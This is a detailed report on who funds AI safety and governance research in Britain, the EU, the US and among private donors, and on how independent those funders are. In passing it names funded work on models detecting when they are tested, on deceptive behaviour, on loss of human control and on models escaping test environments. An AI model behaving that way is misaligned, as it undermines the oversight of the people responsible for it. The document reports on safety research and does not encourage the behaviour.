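ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the four subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are defences against misuse of a model, and control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm. Both are mainly technical, as is alignment. Governance researchers had their best chance of funding under societal resilience, although the institute also accepted other ideas that fitted its purpose. It reserved no part of the fund for governance.

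Unlike the systemic grants, the fund was open to universities and non-profits outside Britain. Its payment terms may still have put off small institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* specifies monthly payments in arrears, after the researchers have reported on agreed milestones, with an advance only in exceptional cases. A university can usually pay a researcher while it waits for reimbursement, but a think tank with three employees may not be able to. General support from a philanthropist, which can be spent on salaries and rent, is much more useful to such an organisation than the amount suggests.

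Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This rule makes it less likely that the fund merely replaced philanthropic money. It may also have discouraged institutes that already had a funder for the same line of research. It did not favour governance researchers over technical ones.

### The Alignment Project and its partners

The Alignment Project is by far the AI Security Institute's largest grant scheme. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had more than £27 million by February 2026, when the institute named the first 60 winners. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, and its staff helped those applicants improve their plans before outside experts reviewed the full proposals. If the whole £27 million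 went to the 60 winners, the average award was about £450,000.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the project's two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try, and designing systems that do not try. Little governance research fits either challenge. The winners at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, for instance, will study whether models can detect when they are being tested. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), the two-year grant will support five full-time researchers. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a way of making the results of AI training easier to predict.

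The clearest exception is a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They and their colleagues will use mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape what people do, to work out better arrangements around AI systems in use. They will ask, among other things, what developers should make an AI system remember or forget. The institute hopes the results will help both policymakers and developers, so it is fair to call the project partly governance. A technical programme can therefore fund some institutional research, but we cannot infer from one example how common such projects are among the other awards.

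Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the total, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. If the total includes those credits, the two companies supplied 39% of it. The credits cover computing time, which is of little use to researchers who need salaries to study treaties. The other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. UKRI, which runs Britain's research councils, and the public research agency ARIA also belong to the coalition, so adding their AI spending to the £27 million could count the same money twice.

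It is unclear whether the scheme will continue. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round that summer. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, by August the institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A count that repeats the £27 million entered for 2026 in every later year would be wrong.

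### ARIA and the research councils

Other parts of the British state spend far more on research than the institute does, but it is hard to say how much of that money counts as AI governance funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme funds research into mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. It adds substantially to technical safety funding but offers little to researchers who study laws or institutions.

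ARIA works on many technologies, so a tally of AI safety funding should count its AI safety programmes separately rather than use its total budget. DSIT planned £184 million for the agency in 2025/26, and the department's later accounts show spending of £152 million. The plan raises ARIA's budget to £400 million by 2029/30 but reserves none of the increase for AI safety.

UKRI gave £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a research programme whose work is closer to governance. When DSIT set up the institute in 2023, it listed Responsible AI UK and a related programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides, among the existing British work on AI's effects on society. However, "responsible AI" is a broad term that includes fairness, design, ethics and the use of AI in particular professions. A count of all research on how society should manage AI would include most of this research, but McAleese's tally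 would exclude much of it.

Doctoral training is harder still to classify. McAleese lists £117 million that UKRI announced in 2022 for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of seven priority areas, alongside others such as health, agriculture and defence. An equal split would give it about £17 million, or roughly £4 million a year over a four-year doctorate. UKRI did not promise an equal split, so these figures only indicate scale. Many of those students would also do technical work.

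UKRI has since committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, an average of £400 million a year. At the exchange rate used above, that is about $530 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. But the strategy's priorities include edge computing (running AI on local devices) and more sustainable systems. Counting all £1.6 billion as AI governance funding could therefore make the largest funder's share look very small even if governance researchers received no new grants.

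### How independent the money is

The institute's Treasury money is independent of the largest funder, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the Alignment Project's published list of partners. That list does not show who finances the smaller philanthropic partners, such as Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Some of their money could come from the largest funder, as with the Long-Term Future Fund, so anyone tallying independent funding should check their donors before including them.

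The links between people are easier to see, and they show how small the field is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the Alignment Project's seven expert advisers, runs Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and another adviser, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 awards and whose early donors included Open Philanthropy. The advisers guide the project's direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so Bengio did not necessarily judge LawZero's application.

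The institute's senior staff have closer links to AI companies than to Coefficient Giving. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ to be interim director, according to the AI Security Institute. They may still share many of Coefficient Giving's views about which risks matter, but they did not learn those views by working there.

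The strongest connection is Irving's new organisation, Resolution, which depends on Coefficient Giving's money. Its founding team also includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. They left in the same year that the institute postponed another round, although the institute has not given their departures as the reason. Resolution will also make some grants, so a researcher whom this team rejected at the institute could face some of the same people when applying for Coefficient Giving's money.

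These links do not give Coefficient Giving control over British grants. Few people know enough about alignment to judge a difficult proposal, and the largest funder has paid many of them at some point, so excluding them all would make the panel less competent. Shlegeris can share his expertise with the institute without Coefficient Giving gaining a veto over its awards, just as a medical professor funded by a charity can review government grants.

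The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed every funding partner to score applications by its own criteria. This makes it less likely that one set of preferences decided every award. But companies could help choose research on the safety of products like their own, so the arrangement is more independent of Coefficient Giving than of the AI industry.

Shared expertise can still narrow the questions a field studies, even when nobody is in control. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says the AI Security Institute's staff tried to guard against this by deliberately choosing areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. The awards to economists and other researchers from outside the usual alignment groups are some evidence that they succeeded. But the project broadened only the ways of studying one technical problem. An economist could get money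 to study incentives around AI systems, but a lawyer with a proposal on liability would have found no obvious place to apply. The much smaller systemic grants did broaden the range of problems studied.

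## Public research programmes in the European Union, the United States and Canada

Unlike Britain's institute, the European Commission's AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, and it buys some of the evidence it needs for this from outside researchers.

### Buying research for a regulator

In 2025 the AI Office offered €9.08 million from the Digital Europe Programme for technical help with AI safety, with bids due that August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, links the work to the Commission's powers to monitor companies' compliance, evaluate their models, and request that they reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

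The office divided the tender into six lots, so that bidders could compete for one subject without taking on the rest. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, listed their values:

| Subject of the lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8M |
| Cyber-attacks | €2.0M |
| Loss of human control over AI systems | €1.8M |
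| Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2M |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias, discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2M |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08M |

Contractors on the first five lots do similar work. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a given harm could occur and what level of risk should cause concern. They then build new tests, adapt existing public ones, write a standard template for reporting risks, and brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. The office can also order special studies, such as measuring how much a model helps someone attempting something dangerous.

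A tender of this kind differs from a grant in who chooses the question. A grant applicant usually proposes a question within a broad subject and publishes whatever the research finds. Here, the AI Office set the questions before anybody bid, and the new tests will be private to the Commission. The secrecy is justified, because a company that knew the test could train its model to pass. But a contractor who concluded that the AI Act divides up risks badly could not use this money to write a paper arguing for a different law. In return, the contractor reports to a body that can act on the results, which policy researchers seldom do.

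The non-profit FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the weapons lot. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. GovAI is one of three subcontractors and will help model the threats. SecureBio will supply its existing virology test, develop new ones, and compare AI models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). The €1.8 million averages €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations over three years, about enough to employ one researcher. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will attack models to find their weaknesses.

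The sociotechnical lot went to a very different team, made up of the consultancy Technopolis Group, the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, two other firms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. The project runs until the end of 2028 and includes legal and policy work as well as tests.

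SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that the "same standard consultants" kept winning AI tenders because they knew the paperwork. The two results only partly fit his complaint, because AI safety specialists won one lot and an experienced consultancy won the other. His advice to applicants still suggests a real barrier, since he thought an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner and every bidder would need at least one significant earlier project.

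The AI Office also has its own researchers. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But experts are hard to recruit. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a warning by Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, that national governments were short of money and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies. A tender lets a regulator use outside experts for three years without hiring them.

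### Horizon Europe's grants

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is far larger. Its main work programme for 2026 and 2027 is worth €14 billion, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). However, Horizon Europe covers most of science and industry, and even its calls for "trustworthy AI" include little governance research.

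A January 2026 call offers €221.8 million for trustworthy AI services and other technologies. ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) shows that these include robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds. Another €90 million will pay for trustworthy AI in scientific fields such as advanced materials. In both cases "trustworthy" mostly describes the intended product, so these sums, like UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI, should not be counted as AI governance funding.

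A 2024 call on "Explainable and Robust AI" is closer to AI safety. According to Dham's *Explainable & Robust AI*, it offered €15 million, or €7.5 million per project, and its aims included more reliable generative AI and greater transparency and accountability. But the research questions listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, are mainly for computer scientists. They include how to combine machine learning with explicit reasoning, how systems can keep learning after their initial training, and how speech and text software can handle different cultures.

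DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* records 131 proposals for a €15 million budget, which had room for two projects of the stated size. The Commission had originally planned to spend €30 million on the same topic but cancelled that version in November 2023, according to Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-01-06*. Adding up published calls without checking for cancellations could therefore give a total of €45 million when only €15 million was available.

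The grants also favour large teams. In the wider, multi-topic 2024 call, one project coordinated from Liverpool has 15 other participants, and another coordinated from Maroussi, Greece, has 16. If a €7.5 million project had 16 members, each would get an average of about €470,000 over the life of the project. That would help a university department already in such a network, but a new policy institute would first have to persuade a consortium to admit it.

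Some of the funded work touches on governance. In June 2026, HaDEA, the EU agency that manages many of these grants, announced a workshop where six projects would discuss how to turn principles such as accountability and fairness into practical methods and decisions (HaDEA, 2026). One of the six, AIXPERT, is building a platform meant to make AI systems easier to explain and hold to account. A regulator might well use the results, but the project is mainly engineering.

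### Open Philanthropy's money inside an American programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, opened a programme on AI safety. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set out a budget of $10 million for each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024, subject to the availability of funds. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF to pass on to researchers. If the full budget was spent, the other $15 million would have come from public money, three times Open Philanthropy's share.

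Open Philanthropy may have had more influence over the programme's existence than its quarter of the budget suggests. NSF opened the programme after a year of negotiation, and *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post that publicised the call, described Open Philanthropy's support as essential to creating it. That description was part of a thank-you message, which is not strong evidence of what NSF would have done without the support. If the description is right, $5 million of private money helped direct $15 million of public money to a subject that Open Philanthropy already cared about.

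Open Philanthropy had much less power over the individual awards, because NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Staff of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews. NSF also shares the researchers' progress reports with them. The staff could not take part in any application, even as unpaid collaborators.

Universities and research non-profits in the United States could apply for grants of up to $800,000 over at most three years or up to $1.5 million over at most four. Applicants had to state precisely what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and show how they would test this. NSF welcomed work on detecting abnormal behaviour and on understanding the internal logic of trained models. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and did not invite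 proposals on law, institutions or company practices.

The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, all at universities or their research institutes, according to NSF. The average award was nearly $1 million. Only two project descriptions are specifically about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard are looking for mathematical assurances that it will keep to its intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and Illinois is developing ways to check and enforce limits on what it produces. Many of the other projects come from an older tradition of safety engineering. The University of Virginia's project, for instance, creates rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software might fail, then improves the software. Virginia Tech and Berkeley are working on electricity systems.

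Open Philanthropy's own staff would probably have chosen different projects, so in that respect the partnership did spread out decisions, even though some of the money was not independent. A tally of funders by source of money would credit Open Philanthropy with $5 million and the government with $15 million, while a tally by who picked the grants would credit NSF with all $20 million. Listing both Open Philanthropy's grant to NSF and the whole NSF programme gives a total of $25 million, which is clearly wrong because it counts the $5 million twice.

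The programme was also temporary. It had two application deadlines, the second in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. Some awards may pay salaries until 2027 or 2028, but the programme provided no new money to the field after its two planned years.

### The American and Canadian institutes

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, was much smaller than its British counterpart. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, about a ninth of what Britain planned to spend on its institute in 2025/26. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and brought its purpose closer to the Trump administration's priorities. The centre was to be the industry's main government contact for testing, help develop voluntary standards, assess foreign AI systems, and focus on security risks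 such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

The new purpose leaves room for outside specialists in those risks. SecureBio reports that CAISI gave it a contract for biological threat evaluations before the European Commission did. The small non-profit now sells similar expertise to two governments, which makes it less dependent on either one but does not bring a new question into the field. CAISI's priorities make it less likely to support research on how AI affects workers' rights or elections.

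Canada chose a model more open to academics. Its government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year. The government directs some of the institute's projects through its National Research Council. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that has long supported AI scientists, runs the rest, in which researchers propose their own studies. Outside researchers could therefore receive at most C$50 million, and governance researchers have to share the money for outside research with technical researchers.

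### How much reaches governance researchers

Governance funding is easiest to estimate for the European tender. Coefficient Giving treats model evaluations as technical AI governance, and by that definition all five risk lots qualify. Together they are worth €8 million, or about €2.7 million a year if they all last three years. A stricter count might include only the sociotechnical lot and the weapons lot, which involves SaferAI and GovAI. Those two provide €1 million a year, much of which will pay for technical testing. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's governance RFP offered up to $2 million a year to a single applicant.

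None of NSF's first 11 awards is mainly about governance. Horizon Europe's grants are harder to judge because lawyers and social scientists may work inside a technical consortium. If they received a tenth of the €15 million for explainable and robust AI, they would have €1.5 million spread over several years. The tenth is a guess, but it illustrates how much less than the total budget may reach people who study rules and institutions.

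Most of the university teams that won NSF and Horizon Europe grants are outside the small group of institutes that depend on the largest funder. The organisations on the AI Office's weapons contract overlap with that group much more. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $460,000 in general support in 2023, and GovAI is also a grantee. A public contract gives such institutes a second source of income, but they have to deliver work in return. If an institute caps any single donor's share of its budget, the added income could also let Good Ventures give it more.

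Public money in the EU sometimes reaches different people with different questions. In September 2025 the EU's agency for fundamental rights sought a contractor for legal and technical research on how to protect those rights when organisations use AI (FRA, 2025). The AI Office's sociotechnical lot similarly covers bias and discrimination, which critics in 2023 feared the field would neglect. It is worth €400,000 a year, shared among five organisations and academics from two universities.

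## Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the donor advisers

Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research. Its money comes from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt, so its funding is independent of Good Ventures. In February 2025 the foundation chose 27 projects for a new programme on the science of AI safety, and it later put their value at more than $10 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. An even split would give each project about $370,000.

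Very little of this programme concerns AI governance. Schmidt Sciences has since renamed it Science of Trustworthy AI and added 21 projects on inference-time compute, which means letting a model do more calculation before it answers. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin lead two of them. The foundation also ran three calls in 2026, the first two of which appear in *Funding* (2026), a list of AI safety funders:

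- The main call offered up to $5 million for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems.
- A pilot on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour.
- A call on the safety of many AI agents acting together offered up to $1 million per project. Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's ARIA were joint funders, and the $10 million maximum covers all five of them.

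The third call is the closest to governance, since people who study markets and institutions know something about how large groups of agents behave, but a law school would have struggled to win any of these grants.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 at $20 million. It had to estimate because Schmidt Sciences published no totals for the calls and had announced no winners by 1 November. The figure excludes AI2050, a separate Schmidt fellowship programme for academics. AI2050 may well support more governance research than the safety programme does, because some of its fellows study AI's effects on society. But it also funds a lot of ordinary computer science, so adding all of it to a governance total would repeat the mistake of counting UKRI's whole AI budget.

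### How Jaan Tallinn's fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Tallinn's main channel for giving, supports far more governance research. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, of which about $29 million, or 86%, was for organisations working on AI.

In SFF's S-process, each Recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. Suppose a Recommender values the first $100,000 for institute X at 10 points, the second $100,000 for X at 4, and the first $100,000 for institute Y at 6. The Recommender's first $100,000 goes to X, the second to Y, and the third to X. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values each additional dollar given on their advice.

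SFF had twelve Recommenders in 2025, six on the Main Track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. It also used a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth member whose curves are the average of the others'. This helps applicants that many Recommenders like a little, which partly offsets the method's bias toward applicants that one Recommender loves.

Support for four organisations with governance work came from very different places:

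| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,022,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

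GovAI, one of the field's best-known institutes, got nothing from the Main Track. If the Main Track's six Recommenders had been the whole committee, GovAI might well have received no grant. Part of the difference may come from the order of allocation, since a Recommender has less reason to add money once others have covered an applicant's needs. The Simon Institute depended entirely on the Main Track. MIRI's case is awkward because two of the Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run it, but nearly all of its money came from the Freedom Track.

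In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. These pledges account for $9.7 million of the $34.33 million, including $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000. SFF's stated aims include a more diverse set of funders and more independent recipients. If an institute also limits Good Ventures' share of its budget, a dollar from a new donor could bring in money from Tallinn and let the institute accept more from Good Ventures.

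SFF does not separate governance from technical work, but it names most recipients. If they are sorted by main activity, sixteen think tanks and policy research groups received $7.1 million, or 21% of the total. Adding the eight organisations that mainly campaign, promote legislation, go to court, help whistleblowers or monitor AI companies raises the figure to $11.7 million, about a third. Other people would classify some recipients differently, especially MIRI, which does both technical research and policy work.

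That is much more than governance researchers could get from the British institute's systemic grants, but it is still small compared with what the largest funder gives. The $7.1 million for all sixteen organisations is only slightly more than the $5.75 million a year that Good Ventures' 2025 grant provides to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) alone. A third of the $7.1 million went to GovAI, RAND and IAPS, which the largest funder already supported.

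### What Tallinn wants to pay for

Tallinn differs more clearly from other funders in the policies he favours. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk, but Tallinn, in the guidance he gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supports restrictions including certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws, compulsory labels, committees with veto power, and off-switches. He also wants constructive work, such as safety specifications and controls built into computer hardware.

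Tallinn is also funding SFF's inspection prize, worth $5–20 million, which is meant to get rival AI companies to start inspecting one another under independent supervision. Before a model's release, the inspectors would look for security problems such as leaks from the laboratory or the model escaping its test environment. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus another $5 million to match contributions from other funders.

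The grants are more varied than the guidance. In 2025 they supported MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank that is much friendlier to new technology. The think tank received $777,000. Coefficient Giving had said that some conservative groups might not be a good fit for Good Ventures, so Tallinn's money can fill that gap.

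### A second fortune joins the fund

In 2026 SFF's main round recommended $63.13 million, nearly twice the previous year's total. The increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is also behind Good Ventures, rather than from an independent funder. Moskovitz accounted for $29.03 million of the round. Tallinn, the only Funder in 2025, accounted for the other $34.10 million, about the same amount as the year before.

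Counting grants by fund would therefore show SFF's growth reducing the largest funder's share, while counting them by the source of the money would attribute 46% of SFF's round to the person who pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Tallinn's total giving may still have risen, since he also promised money for the inspection prize and another new platform.

Twelve part-time Recommenders, rather than Coefficient Giving's own team, evaluated the applications for Moskovitz's $29 million, which made the evaluation somewhat more independent. A governance researcher whom that team had turned down therefore had another chance at Moskovitz's money. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, many donors can rely on one team of advisers.

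It is less clear how good a chance each applicant gets. Mowshowitz, who has served as a Recommender four times, described the round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). More than 200 applications remained after a first filter, and SFF expected Recommenders to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application if none of that time went to discussion. Mowshowitz usually spends more time than that and still found it impossible to keep track of all the applications, though his overall view of the process remained positive.

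The Recommenders' decisions were not final either. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF's rounds, acknowledged that it had not facilitated some of the grants they recommended. The company also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. Of the four it has named, three (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received SFF grants the year before. The panel's opinions were not binding, but an applicant may reasonably dislike having competitors for the same money comment on its proposal.

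### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to open a similar process to any large donor. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the online forum LessWrong and helped build SFF's software. Donors can choose projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or bring in their own. They commit nothing in advance and pay a 5% fee on what they give, of which 2 percentage points go to the evaluators.

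When two donors want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one has $10 million to spend, another has $5 million, and both would give a project $300,000, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000. Lightcone Commons presents this as a remedy for the familiar problem in philanthropy of every donor hoping somebody else will pay first. No donor or evaluator can block a grant that another donor wants to make.

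Habryka had forecast $15–25 million for the first round, but by 1 November the platform expected its grants to total about $45 million. One recipient, the prediction site Manifold Markets, reported an award of $275,000. It is hard to tell how much of the $45 million was independent of the largest funder. The tentative list at launch had Tallinn giving $10 million if others matched it, Moskovitz about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and a related fund about $2 million each. These pledges add up to roughly $24 million, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has no full breakdown of the final sum by donor.

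Some of LTFF's $2 million could be counted three times, as a grant by Open Philanthropy, as spending by LTFF and as an award by Lightcone Commons. Open Philanthropy used to provide about half of LTFF's budget. LTFF closed in August 2026 and is passing most of its remaining money to applicants through Lightcone Commons, a new platform.

The shared system saves applicants a lot of work because one form can now reach several donors. Lightcone Commons takes in applications from LTFF, the open funding platform Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* offers another route, through a programme that the non-profit Ought sponsors. But a badly written form, or a project the evaluators find dull, can also fail with all the donors at once.

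### The advisers and pooled funds

Four organisations that advise donors or make grants from private pools of money plan to grow much faster than Schmidt Sciences or Tallinn. They are also much harder to apply to. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these figures:

| Organisation | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | $200M | An aim, since removed from its website | Occasional calls, none open on 1 November |
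| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | up to $100M | All its causes, including animal welfare | By email, but most get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | about $100M | Money it plans to "mobilize", which need not mean grants | No unsolicited requests |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $25–40M | Outside estimates | No open application |

Longview advises rich donors and runs private funds for them. Its figures need the most careful reading. It reported directing over $75 million in 2025, but that covers all its work, including nuclear weapons policy. In mid-2026, an estimate of $350 million for the year circulated. It came from doubling the half-year increase, from $89 million to $266 million, in a running total on Longview's website. Longview's own aim was $200 million, and more recently it has said only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

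Some of that money supports governance. Longview Philanthropy said its AI team's subjects for 2025 included American policy advocacy, hardware mechanisms for controlling AI and the possible sentience of digital minds. But it shares reports on its private funds only with donors so that it can support risky or confidential projects. Outsiders can't work out how much Longview spends on governance research, or how often it supports the same institutes as Coefficient Giving, which paid for some of Longview's early operations.

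Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Its only named AI programme is governance, which has one grants director. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund more or less alone and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, mostly to fill urgent gaps. Manifund estimates that the fund has given $47 million in all, but its database itemises only 9% of that, too little to divide the total between governance and technical work.

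Astralis has been more open about where its money comes from. It pools contributions from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates, and refuses money from governments, the major AI companies and those companies' employees. That makes it more independent of the industry than most funders in this field. It is unclear whether the largest funder is among the donors. Astralis mainly supports international cooperation in Asia, including China, and efforts to build European countries' capacity to govern AI.

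Another European donor, the German investor Jan Beckers, started a fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, or roughly €7–17 million a year. Unlike the four organisations in the table, it takes applications at any time, and its subjects include international agreements and how to verify them.

### A new question about middle powers

Among the new funders, the Astralis Foundation asked the clearest governance question, which was how countries other than the United States and China could help make advanced AI safe. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a request for proposals it ran with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on this question, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October 2026.

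Astralis has in mind countries such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, as well as the EU. It thinks they have some leverage over the two main AI powers because they supply parts of the chip industry and have capital, talent and large markets. They could also test models as independent third parties or verify an agreement between rivals that do not trust each other. Astralis wanted to fund work on showing these governments what is at stake for them, building their leverage, using it to make AI safer, and helping the great powers coordinate. It would also fund efforts to get more people working on the subject.

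Coefficient Giving's governance RFP, which closed nine months earlier, had included international governance but emphasised cooperation between the main states. Astralis started with the other countries, so a specialist in Korean industrial policy or Dutch export controls had a clear reason to apply. A first application was supposed to take less than an hour, and applicants could expect a final decision within eight weeks. The $10 million exceeds what SFF recommended for all sixteen think tanks and policy groups in 2025.

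Astralis changed which countries it would pay researchers to study, but its assumptions about AI are mostly familiar. It expects that systems able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and the dangers it describes include new weapons, unchecked power in a few hands, and humanity losing control. Its advisers also come largely from the established field. Markus Anderljung works at GovAI, Robert Trager leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Yoshua Bengio also advises Britain's Alignment Project. SFF had recommended grants to both GovAI and the Oxford initiative a year earlier.

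### Several judgements or one community

Overlaps between funders are easiest to see by looking at a grantee. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) among its main supporters. This funding may be less diverse than the list suggests. SFF's 2025 recommendation was for $919,000, about 3% of the total, and $719,000 of that was a matching pledge. CSET has itself received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so its contribution may not be independent money.

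Other money can be counted twice within a single list of funders. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, which was 30% of all donations on that platform that year. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eric Schmidt also helped fund the grants OpenAI announced in 2023, and Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund are both partners in the Alignment Project. In each case, a tally has to credit either the original donors or the shared fund, not both.

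The people overlap even more than the money. Zhang sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme with Ajeya Cotra, who once led technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. Michael Belinsky, who ran the Schmidt programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Three of the six Recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again in 2025. Mowshowitz, Soares and the writer Scott Alexander have been evaluators for both SFF and Lightcone Commons.

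One could conclude that these funders are a single community with separate sources of money. They share many assumptions about catastrophic risk and assess one another's projects. They may even be exposed to the same financial shock. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI, but offers no figures. If he is right, a crash could shrink both fortunes at once, a risk that an HHI calculated from their grants would not reflect.

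That conclusion goes too far for researchers already in the field. Recommenders who read the same application and drew on the same fortune disagreed about GovAI, with some giving it nothing and others $318,000. Someone who wants to design a compulsory off-switch, or who works at a conservative think tank, may get a different answer from Tallinn's fund than from Coefficient Giving.

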